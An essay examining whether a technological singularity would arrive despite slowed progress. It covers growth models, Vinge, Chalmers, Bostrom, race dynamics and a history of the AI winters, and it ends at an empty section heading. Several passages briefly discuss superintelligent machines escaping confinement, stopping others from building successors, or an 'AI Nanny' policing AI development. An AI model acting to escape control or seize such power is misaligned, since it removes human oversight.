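# Whether a technological singularity needs continued technological growth

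## What a singularity is, and what slower progress can mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines take over the development of technology from people, and their intelligence then rises rapidly to superintelligence, far above that of the most capable human. Mathematicians first discussed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it between the 1980s and the 2000s.

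Some people who expect a singularity also make a stronger claim, which we will call the inevitability claim. They say that a singularity will come whatever the pace of human progress, and that slumps, bans or even the fall of a civilisation could only change the date. The claim rests on the takeover point, the level of technology at which machines can carry on technological development without human researchers. Even if people reach that level slowly and with interruptions, machines can continue from there. Whether the claim holds up depends a good deal on what its defenders mean by "singularity" and what kind of slowdown they have in mind.

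### Three senses of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well behaved. For example, 1/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. The word's use for technology goes back to an obituary, *John von Neumann*, in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology". That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people know them. Ulam's sentence combines the speed of change with the limit of what anyone can foresee, and it does not mention thinking machines. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that people's interests might shift and "the present curiosities in science may cease", which is nearly the opposite prospect.

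Later writers separated these ideas and added another. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term and finds three main groups among them: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already distinguished the same three ideas in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), where he pointed out that they support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Someone who extends today's growth curves to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, is forecasting a world that believers in the horizon think nobody can forecast. That person is also assuming much slower progress than believers in an intelligence explosion expect.

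Kurzweil (2001), the best-known advocate of accelerating change, argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology, like biological evolution, uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so the rate of progress itself rises exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money, which adds to the growth. Any single method follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, but engineers then move to a new one, and on Kurzweil's account overall growth remains exponential.

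In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book on the singularity, Kurzweil assumes that computing power V is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, so V = c₁W. He also assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is exponential growth, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). If the resources that people spend on computing also grow exponentially, W becomes a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate is itself growing exponentially. Neither curve reaches infinity in finite time. Kurzweil also considers equations that do, in which growth rises faster than in proportion to knowledge, but doubts them because matter and energy seem to be finite. The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects to the name "singularity" for the same reason that these exponential curves never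 reach infinity. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) points out that an exponential such as 2^t has a finite slope everywhere and is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Kurzweil uses "the singularity" to mean the steep part of an accelerating curve of technological change. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes a future period in which this change is so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil treats machines that design machines as one more stage on a curve that was already accelerating. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he expects the acceleration to continue once technology "takes full control of its own progression". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the word in roughly this way in July 2026, when he said that "we are now in the singularity" and described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive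 tipping point.

In this sense, fast growth is part of the definition of a singularity. Kurzweil estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, because the rate was doubling every decade. If the rate stayed constant, the century would bring only 100 years of progress. Technology might still advance very far eventually, but there would be no period of very rapid progress.

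In the appendix, Kurzweil treats recessions, including the Great Depression, as a weak cycle on top of exponential growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been anyway. If he is right, a slump causes no delay. But his observation concerns downturns of some years within roughly a century of strong growth, so it is weak evidence about a slowdown that lasts for generations.

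*Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) focuses on the unpredictability of the future, describing science fiction writers who "felt an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine minds greater than their own. Vinge thought von Neumann had only normal progress in mind, which Vinge did not consider enough for a singularity. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, there would be a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version of the claim that the future is unpredictable with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, whose moves could be predicted only by someone who played chess as well as it did.

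On this view, the wall comes from a gap between minds, which is just as wide whether the greater minds arrive in 2030 or in 2730. Growth has to last long enough for somebody to build them, but after that its pace makes no difference to the wall. Sandberg, however, gives rapid change as a separate reason prediction might fail. That reason weakens when change slows, because people who have centuries to get used to each new thing can probably predict some way ahead.

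The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

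Good's argument depends on human researchers to advance technology until the first such machine is built, but not afterwards. A singularity in Good's sense therefore needs growth only to reach this takeover point, and that growth need not be fast, smooth or accelerating. Sandberg's linear takeover model illustrates this. Human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence rises along a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt, and the two meet at t = (X − a)/b. Halving b doubles the wait but does not prevent the crossing. The model assumes that b stays above zero, which a real slowdown might put in doubt.

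The takeover point may come at a lower level of capability than Good's ultraintelligent machine, since machines need not outdo every human at everything to keep research going without people. The takeover may also happen in stages. According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, AI will probably take over improving software first and producing chips last.

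Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, treats Good's mechanism as perhaps the core sense of the term. In a later reply to commentators, he defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence "as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn". The inevitability claim is most plausible in this sense, and "singularity" without qualification has this meaning from here on.

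### Four ways for progress to slow

A slowdown can be a drag, which delays a given level of technology, or a cap, which keeps technology below that level permanently. The claim that a singularity is inevitable amounts to saying that every slowdown is a drag.

First, growth may continue steadily at a lower rate. If growth lasts, the lower rate only delays a singularity, because any constant positive rate eventually passes any finite level. Slow growth also has plenty of precedent. Bostrom (2009) notes that in the early days of the human species, tens of thousands of years would pass without much accumulation of technology, and that slow beginning still led to the present.

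Growth may instead fade, with each year's rate a little lower than the last. Sandberg describes how this could happen if the universe holds only a finite stock of useful facts and each discovery makes the next one harder. Knowledge X then follows a logistic equation, X′(t) = r(K − X)X, where r sets the speed and K is the limit of what anyone can know. Growth looks exponential while X is small and dies away as X nears K. This is a drag if the takeover point lies below K and a cap if it lies above. Vinge imagined computer hardware levelling off because engineers cannot automate the design work needed to improve it further, so that progress ends in a golden age with no singularity.

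However, a falling growth rate caps the total only if it falls quickly enough. Sandberg also observes that a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light reaches a volume proportional to the cube of elapsed time. If its growth depended on that volume, the percentage rate would fall towards zero, but the total would still eventually pass every finite level.

Progress can also reverse when a society loses techniques it once had. A single loss is a drag if growth resumes afterwards. Repeated losses are a cap if they happen faster than people can recover from them, and so is a single loss that destroys the means of recovery.

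Lastly, people may stop advancing technology on purpose. Unlike the other slowdowns, this one involves no technical barrier, so people could resume whenever they chose. A deliberate stop is therefore a drag while it lasts, and becomes a cap only if everyone who could resume refuses to in every later generation.

A cap on machine intelligence can also lie above the takeover point, in which case machines would take over but never become superintelligent. Walsh expects machines to surpass human intelligence but doubts that runaway improvement will follow. If the first generation of a self-improving system gains half its starting intelligence, and each later generation gains half as much as the one before, the gains are 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. They never add up to more than 1, so the system never gets past double its starting intelligence.

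### The same distance at different speeds

As an invented example, suppose an index of technology stands at 1 today and the takeover point is 32, five doublings away. Nobody knows the real distance, or whether one index could measure it. If the index grows at a constant rate g, compounded continuously, it reaches 32 after (ln 32)/g years. That is about 173 years at 2% annual growth and about 693 years at 0.5%.

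If growth starts at 2% a year but the rate itself shrinks by 1% a year, the rate after t years is 0.02e^(−0.01t). Adding it up over all future time gives 0.02/0.01 = 2, so technology can never grow to more than e², or about 7.4, times its starting level. It therefore never reaches the takeover point of 32, however long people keep improving it.

If the growth rate shrinks by only 0.5% a year, the ceiling rises to e⁴, about 55 times today's technology, and technology reaches the takeover point after some 403 years. Shrinkage of more than about 0.58% a year keeps technology from ever reaching that point, while slower shrinkage only delays it. Somebody living through the first few decades would have trouble telling which was happening. Comparing levels of technology wouldn't settle it either. The path whose growth rate shrinks by 1% a year never reaches the takeover point, but after a century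 it stands at 3.5 times today's technology. Steady growth of 0.5% a year, which eventually does reach the point, has by then produced only 1.6 times today's technology and takes about 390 years to overtake the other path.

The calculation so far leaves out events that could permanently end technological progress, such as human extinction. If such an event has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance of reaching a singularity is the chance of avoiding one until then. For constant growth at rate g, that chance is 32^(−0.001/g).

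| Path to 32 times today's technology | Years needed | Chance of arriving, with a 0.1% yearly risk of a permanent end |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 2% growth | 173 | 84% |
| 2%, with one collapse that halves the level | 208 | 81% |
| 2%, with a deliberate stop of 100 years | 273 | 76% |
| 2% at first, the rate shrinking by 0.5% a year | 403 | 67% |
| Steady 0.5% growth | 693 | 50% |
| 2% at first, the rate shrinking by 1% a year | never (ceiling at 7.4 times) | 0% |

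Steady growth of 0.5% a year only slows progress, yet it lowers the chance of a singularity from 84% to 50%. At 0.01% a year, nearer to the pace of early prehistory, reaching a singularity would take about 34,700 years, and the chance of getting there would be less than one in a quadrillion. A delay alone can therefore make a singularity much less likely. Good also thought timing mattered. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the "early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine.

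The result assumes that the risk depends only on how much time passes. That is true of an asteroid impact, but the risk of a war fought with new weapons depends at least partly on the technology. Suppose instead that each doubling of technology carried a fixed 3.4% chance of ending everything and the passing of years carried none. Both steady paths would then have the same 84% chance of arriving, since both go through the same five doublings. People could also use a delay to reduce the risk. If they stopped for a century at the outset and used the time to halve the yearly risk from then on, their chance of arriving would be about 83%, almost what it would have been had they never stopped.

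## The argument that it would come anyway

The inevitability claim is the conclusion of an argument with four premises, which its defenders seldom set out together:

1. Machines that can carry on technological development without people are physically possible, and human researchers are able to build them.
2. Human progress does not end for good, or fade away, below the takeover point.
3. Once somebody is able to take the last step, somebody does.
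4. The machines then design better machines, and go on doing so until there is superintelligence.

None of the premises specifies a speed, so a defender can accept a slump of fifty or five hundred years without abandoning any of them. The premises need very different kinds of support. Whether the machines are possible depends on physics and human ability, so a growth curve can't settle it. The premise about progress covers all of future history, and it would be false if growth ever stopped permanently or shrank too quickly.

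The premise that somebody will take the last step looks the easiest to satisfy, because one willing builder may be enough, while a refusal has to hold everywhere and in every generation. But some risk every year doesn't make it certain that somebody will eventually build the machines, if that risk shrinks fast enough. A worldwide refusal with a constant 1% chance of breaking down each year has about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years and no chance of lasting forever. Suppose instead that refusing becomes a habit, so that the yearly risk starts at 1% and shrinks by 2% a year. The risks over all future time then add up to 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, and the refusal has a chance of e^(−0.5), or about 61%, of never breaking down.

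The claim that a singularity would come anyway also assumes that machines will keep improving machines. The pace of human progress has no bearing on whether they do, and progress could still stall after machines take over the work.

### Vinge's argument from competition

The best-known version of the claim is in Vinge's 1993 essay: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the idea to a 1983 piece in which Vinge wrote that people could be surer of the outcome than of the technical route to it. The 1993 essay added a reason to expect that people would go through with it.

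Vinge is confident that a singularity can happen partly because it could happen in several ways. He lists superhumanly intelligent computers, large computer networks combined with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. If one of these fails, another may work. But he notes that all except the biological route depend on better computer hardware, so trouble with hardware could make the other three fail together.

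Vinge argues that if a singularity can happen, rivalry will make it happen. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he writes, progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A government that forbids an advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also argues that rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

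A strength of this argument is that it doesn't require anyone to want superintelligence. A company buys better design software because its competitor has, an army automates its logistics for the same reason, and together these decisions move everyone towards the takeover point. But the argument assumes that several rivals can always take the next step, that none of them can stop the others, and that they cannot check on one another well enough to hold back together. Vinge supports the argument with a general account of how competitors behave, not with cases of governments that tried and failed to forbid a technology.

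The argument also doesn't support the premise that progress will continue. Competition gives people a reason to take whatever steps are available, but it can't guarantee that further steps will be available or that an industrial economy will still exist to make them possible. Military rivalry makes it more likely that somebody will build the machines, but it could also destroy that economy and leave nobody able to build them.

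Vinge allows for one way a singularity might never come. At an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge thought, his golden age without a singularity, in which hardware levels off, might begin in the early 2000s.

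A shortfall of a factor of ten billion would not by itself prevent a singularity. Closing it would take about 33 doublings, or some fifty years at one doubling every eighteen months, compared with fifteen years for a factor of a thousand. The levelling off makes the delay permanent, because in this scenario people need help from clever machines to build cleverer ones, and the machines they already have are not good enough to help. The "if" in Vinge's sentence therefore covers both physical possibility and the assumption that human-led progress does not run out too early. A sceptic about inevitability would question that assumption.

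Five years later Vinge seemed to take this outcome seriously. In an email discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he called it foolish to bet but ranked possible futures by likelihood, and he put "no Singularity" second because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Only a very fast takeoff in finely distributed computer systems ranked higher. He also endorsed a summary of his thesis in which superhuman intelligence is "a plausible eventuality if our technical progress proceeds for another few years". In 2007 he worked out scenarios for a future without a singularity.

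In 1993 Vinge considered the singularity unavoidable, but he did not think its character was fixed. He wrote that people start the process and have some freedom to set its initial conditions, much as a small push can set off an avalanche. He admitted that it may be hard to tell which push is the right one.

### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

Chalmers's 2010 paper sets out the case in three steps, so that opponents have to say which one they reject. He argues that human-level AI will arrive before long, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each step carries the qualification "absent defeaters".

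He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, so his forecast depends on how research goes in particular decades. A forecast in centuries could still come true after a generation or two without progress, but a severe enough slowdown would make it wrong. Steady growth of 0.5% a year, which took almost seven centuries in the earlier example, may already be too slow.

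Chalmers also does not rely on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Judging by the history of AI up to 2010, he thought the biggest obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and that hardware trends were a poor guide to when anyone would find them. His main argument starts from the premise that the brain is a machine, in the sense of a system of parts that interact according to laws. He argues that people will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal workings closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and that such an emulation would be an AI.

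Chalmers also argues from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster. In his reply to commentators, he gives this argument a secondary role, partly because of an objection from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Intelligence may evolve only by extraordinary luck, on very few planets, and anyone who wonders about it must live on one of them. Evolution's success on Earth would then be weak evidence that producing intelligence is easy.

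These arguments make a fair case that human-level AI is possible, but a weaker case that people will reach it. Chalmers defends the step about emulation partly by pointing out that scientists are gradually learning more about biological machines, with no apparent limit to their progress. This assumes continued growth in neuroscience and computing, if not in chips, so the argument still depends on progress in general even without Moore's law.

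To get beyond the human level, Chalmers expects researchers to use an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, but brain emulation may not be, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. The final step, to superintelligence, depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which says that more intelligent systems are better at designing intelligent systems by at least a proportionate amount. He regards this as the crucial assumption. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind the idea are scientifically implausible. AI research now offers evidence on whether machine improvement can sustain itself.

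Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a lack of resources. Motivational defeaters include disinclination and active prevention by law, money or military force. He does not define a defeater as whatever would prevent a singularity, because the argument would then reduce to the claim that a singularity will come unless something prevents it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in an account of one of Chalmers's talks published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, took Chalmers's qualification about defeaters to cover roughly anything that might get in the way.

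The narrower definition keeps the argument from being trivial, but it makes slow progress hard to classify. A defeater stops people from using a capacity they have. If research dwindles before anyone knows how to emulate a brain, people never had the capacity, and the prediction about emulation fails. Yet Chalmers counts a nuclear war that sets technology back as a defeater, and he concedes that the line between blocking a capacity and never having it is blurry. This hardly matters for his purposes, but it matters more for the inevitability claim, because someone could accept that there will be a singularity "absent defeaters", agree that no war or ban is coming, and still doubt that progress will last long enough.

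Later in the paper, Chalmers sorts the obstacles into three kinds. First, intelligence might not amplify itself, perhaps because the gains shrink with each generation, as in Walsh's example. Second, the abilities that do amplify themselves might not improve other abilities, so that machines become superb programmers without becoming much better at science or at making peace. Third, the capacities might all exist but go unused. Chalmers is inclined to think this third kind, which includes the defeaters, is the most serious. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely.

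He thinks it entirely possible that people will try to prevent the development of such machines, but doubts that they could do so indefinitely. When he discussed the matter at the US military academy at West Point, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try, because prevention would make a foreign power more likely to develop them first. This is Vinge's argument again, made by people close to the kind of institution that would have to decide. Their agreement is weak evidence, since it comes from one conversation about a hypothetical choice.

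Machines might also decline to build more intelligent successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they concluded that such successors would not be in their interest. They might have the power to stop others from building them as well. A believer in inevitability can answer that it takes only one machine that greatly values building better machines. Chalmers accepts this if that machine is the first of its kind. If it comes later, existing machines may be able to control it.

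The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed using this possibility deliberately, by building an "AI Nanny" that would watch for attempts to create more advanced AI and prevent them. Chalmers objects that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready a more intelligent rival would probably exist. An enormous coordinated project might avoid the problem, but he doubts one is feasible. His objection depends on rivals moving quickly. If their progress were slow, the nanny's builders would have more time to finish, so a slowdown that looked like only a delay could let someone impose a permanent stop.

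### Whether the point of no return has passed

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Hutter (2012) agrees with almost all of Chalmers's analysis but thinks a singularity may be "already now unavoidable". He notes that most people place the point of no return at the appearance of the first superintelligent machines, but he thinks it may have come earlier.

This point of no return is different from the takeover point, because people could be committed to reaching a level of technology long before they reach it. Hutter's argument is political. He says that resisting technology or market forces is "very difficult (but not impossible)", as the long discussions about climate change illustrate. Preventing research on general AI would be similarly difficult, he argues, and preventing the development of faster computers even more so. He compares society to a spaceship close to a black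 hole that might escape in principle but lacks the engines to do it.

Yet Hutter also names disinclination as the most likely defeater, though not a very likely one. The two opinions are compatible if "unavoidable" means something like "avoidable only by an effort that people will probably not make". That is much weaker than inevitability, though the spaceship comparison makes it sound stronger. A ship is limited to the engines it left with, whereas people can create new institutions, and a serious accident might within months change what they are willing to support. The climate talks are also a better example of slow agreement than of impossible agreement, and a slow agreement might still come in time if progress towards the takeover point were also slow.

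The market forces that Hutter describes as pushing technology forward would disappear if a society collapsed. He lists self-destruction and natural catastrophe among the obstacles, but assumes for the rest of the paper that none of these obstacles occurs. His point of no return therefore concerns people's willingness to stop technological development, and does not establish that they will be able to continue it.

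### Why the pace might not matter

Vinge and Hutter both argue that people will be under pressure to keep developing technology. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives a reason to think that the speed and direction of their efforts make little difference in the end. His technological completion conjecture is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease".

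It rests on the idea that progress in one area makes progress in others easier. Even if governments neglect a technology for a century, instruments and general understanding improve in the meantime, until a tiny effort is enough to develop it or somebody reaches the same capability by an indirect route. Funding decisions would then change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually arrive. Bostrom adds that this is consistent with a history in which the Industrial Revolution never happened and invention continued only at a slow, steady pace. Applied to machines that can do research, the argument is very nearly the inevitability claim.

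Bostrom explains, however, how one might reject the conjecture. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that it stays out of reach however long people try. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though research in general continues. Because the conjecture is conditional, one can also accept it and still expect development efforts to cease before they are complete.

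A "slowdown" can mean two different things. Research effort can decline, for example because funding dries up or the number of researchers falls. If it declined far enough, the conjecture's condition would no longer hold, and nothing would follow from the conjecture. Alternatively, people can try as hard as ever but make less and less progress. The condition then holds, but the conjecture itself comes into doubt, because returns would be expected to keep falling if some capabilities were permanently out of reach. Returns could also keep falling if the takeover point were reachable but far off, so falling returns alone can't show whether the conjecture is true.

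Bostrom also warns that a long upward trend need not be permanent. If history moves in cycles, people could see generations of steady accumulation before the gains disappeared again. He rejects the idea that history has been repeating itself forever, because the universe and the human species are too young. But humanity could still be in the rising half of its first cycle.

The conjecture concerns what people become able to do. Bostrom points out that people who have a capability may not use it in a particular way, or at all. Researchers might learn how to build a machine that could take over technological development and then not build it, or build it and use it only for other work. Getting from the conjecture to a singularity still requires Vinge's argument from competition, or another argument that people would build such a machine and let it take over.

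### From "likely" to "inevitable"

Chalmers's paper drew 26 published responses. By his count, about four wholeheartedly endorse the claim that a singularity is likely, eleven or so are at least sympathetic, three are mildly sceptical and about seven are thoroughly sceptical. One of the mild sceptics, the philosopher Prinz (2013), reads the paper as an argument for inevitability and objects in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* that it does not establish this. An outcome that will occur unless defeaters prevent it is only as likely as the absence of defeaters. If war, disease or environmental destruction might intervene, superintelligence may be likely, but it is not inevitable.

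Prinz also objects that the same reasoning would make a catastrophe predictable. If superintelligent machines are to be expected, they have probably appeared somewhere already, and Bostrom's simulation argument suggests that people are living in a simulation run by such machines. The machines would have a motive to shut it down before its inhabitants became a threat. Chalmers replies that superintelligent beings would probably run most of their simulations unobserved, to collect statistics, and would have little to fear from them. He concedes the possibility of more ordinary disasters, saying he is "happy enough with the limited conclusion that absent defeaters there will be a singularity".

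This concession is important because it means that the most careful supposed defender of the inevitability claim does not defend it. Chalmers does write elsewhere in the reply that, as technology progresses, it is "probably" inevitable that somebody will produce an unconfined system above human level. But that remark assumes continued progress, and it concerns whether people could keep such machines confined, not whether they will ever build them.

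One commentator, the physicist Frank Tipler, did argue that a singularity is literally inevitable because, in Chalmers's summary, the laws of physics require it. He reasoned that an ever-expanding universe would lead to contradictions in quantum mechanics, so the universe must eventually collapse. It can collapse without violating the second law of thermodynamics only if something steers the process, which neither unintelligent processes nor carbon-based life could do. If the argument worked, any slowdown could only delay a singularity. Chalmers expects most physicists to dispute the main steps. He adds that, for all Tipler has shown, machines of human intelligence or less might be able to steer the collapse, so even a sound version of the argument would not establish that there will be superintelligence.

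The economist Robin Hanson objected from the other side that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and cultures develop too, and Hanson argued that, given long enough, such trends would produce any level of intelligence without an explosion. Chalmers replies that Hanson has left out the time limit, and that three points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, far short of superintelligence. This exchange shows a difficulty for anyone who defends inevitability by removing the time limit. Slow trends might then eventually lead to very great intelligence without a singularity. The defender can allow any amount of time before the takeover, but the rise that follows must still be rapid to count as a singularity.

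Fisher and Severini describe the same difference in confidence as a split between "strong" and "weak" believers in AI's power to transform society. They count Vinge and Kurzweil as strong believers, who regard the transformation as bound to happen, and Bostrom as a weak one. Bostrom thinks that technological development will probably continue and that superintelligence is probably feasible, but that no one can guarantee either in advance.

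Someone who finds every step of the argument convincing can reasonably think a singularity likely, but that is a much weaker claim than saying nothing could prevent it. If each of the four premises had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 66% chance. If each had a 99% chance, the conclusion would have about a 96% chance.

Fisher and Severini suspect that confidence in even the weaker position comes partly from the stronger one. Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence relies on surveys of experts, and people who think human-level AI is a serious prospect are more likely to answer a survey about it. The response rate was 31%, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. The suspicion is reasonable, though the figures show only that such a bias could exist, not how large it was.

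Fisher and Severini also argue that a believer has to show that technology will go on growing exponentially. They call it stagnation when bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, a steady state when the two keep pace, and a singularity only when innovations pull ahead. But a steady state would be enough for a singularity in Good's sense if it lasted to the takeover point. The believer has to show that permanent stagnation won't set in before then, and past exponential growth does little to guarantee that.

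### When belief in the race feeds the race

People who build AI still make this claim. In January 2026 Quartz reported on an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the transition to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Quartz summarized his view as being that the rewards are so attractive that nobody competing to build it can be trusted to slow down.

Fisher and Severini think that believing human-level AI is inevitable helps to make it so. Anyone convinced that it is coming has a strong reason to get it first, and so do governments and companies that see others preparing to. If it does become inevitable, they write, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. The race is therefore poor evidence that nobody could stop, since it results partly from competitors being told that human-level AI is inevitable.

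If the prophecy is self-fulfilling, there is reason to doubt that the outcome is independent of what people decide, though not to think a singularity unlikely. This objection applies only to part of Vinge's argument. A company can automate its accounts to save money without having any opinion about superintelligence. If ordinary purchases of that kind were enough to bring technology to the takeover point, changing people's beliefs about the race would do little to prevent it.

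How much belief matters depends on what each side stands to gain. Suppose two rivals are each deciding whether to build, and each values the result at 3 if both refrain, 2 if it alone builds, 1 if both build and 0 if only the other builds. If a rival thinks the other will build with probability p, refraining is worth 3(1 − p) and building is worth 2(1 − p) + p, so building is better only when p is above one half. Two rivals who trust each other will therefore both refrain, but they will both build if each becomes convinced that the other will.

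If the value of being the only builder rises from 2 to 4, building is worth 4 − 3p and refraining is worth 3 − 3p. Building is then better whatever the other side does, so reassurance makes no difference. Vinge and the West Point cadets assume a rivalry like this one, in which only enforcement or a change in the payoffs could stop both sides from building. That may be right for a modest advance in automation, where being ahead is useful and the risks are small. It is less obviously right for the last step if the builders believe they might lose control of what they build.

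## The AI winters and what they delayed

An AI winter is a period in which research on artificial intelligence loses funding and standing. The usual count is two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993. Someone who thinks a singularity is inevitable can cite them as stalls that only delayed progress. How well they support that view depends on what stopped, what continued, and how long the winters delayed modern AI.

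### Lighthill and the 1970s

Early AI researchers promised a great deal. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected machines to be able to do every human job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years", as the historian Thomas Haigh recalls in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. By the early 1970s, funders had begun to question what their money was producing.

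Britain's Science Research Council commissioned a survey of AI from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician outside the field, who spent two months reading the literature. The council published it, with replies from other researchers, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill saw some respectable achievements in industrial automation and in computer models of the nervous system. He thought much less of the work meant to connect the two, which was mainly robot building.

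His main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with each step. With ten options at each step, there are 10ⁿ sequences of n steps, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further ahead. Better hardware alone would have helped such programs little. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) adds such mathematical limits to the standard explanations, which include overpromising and weak hardware, but does not claim that the limits alone caused the winters.

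According to the overview published with Lighthill's survey, the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. It is less clear whether the survey caused the funding cuts. Agar (2020), in *What is science for*, shows that the council steered this supposedly independent review at the outset. Haigh goes further, writing that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the leading British centre for AI. Lighthill later maintained that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish.

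In the United States, most of the money for AI research came from the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA. In 1969 Congress restricted the department to basic research with a direct military use. The agency later ended a speech-understanding programme, to which it had committed $3 million a year for five years, without funding the planned continuation. It also moved money out of robotics. Yet the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) records that DARPA's funding for the three leading university laboratories "did not cease or even diminish much". The agency did, however, ask for more reports and more practical results.

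Haigh doubts that there was a general winter in the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, during what were supposedly the worst years. He accepts that the most prominent laboratories may have suffered. Membership measures interest rather than discoveries, so the figures don't rule out slower progress, but they make it hard to say that people abandoned the subject in that decade.

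James Hendler, whose account appears in *NLP Meets the World* (2025), argues that the American cuts took five to ten years to have an effect because projects that were already approved continued until they finished. He counts the cuts among the causes of the winter of the 1980s.

### The collapse of expert systems

Between the winters there was a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from interviews with human specialists. The best known, XCON, configured customers' orders for the computer maker DEC. DEC put the savings from XCON and a related system at more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). Japan had meanwhile begun a large national computing project, which American researchers used to argue for more public money. DARPA responded in 1983 with a programme called Strategic Computing, planned at $1 billion over ten years.

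Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. Sun Microsystems and other companies soon sold cheaper general-purpose workstations that made Lisp machines hard to justify. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in about 1987, putting part of the AI industry out of business. This was the first large effect of cheaper computing on the industry.

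Companies that bought expert systems to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989, Haigh notes, DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems, and few other companies could afford anything similar. DARPA gave up its self-driving land vehicle project at the end of 1987 and moved its computing research towards numerical work.

Public money fell more gradually than private money. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, a year after the Lisp machine market failed, according to the National Research Council. The DARPA budget that contained its basic AI research then shrank from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* (2024).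 By that measure, the winter lasted about 25 years, much longer than the usual dates suggest.

### What carried on

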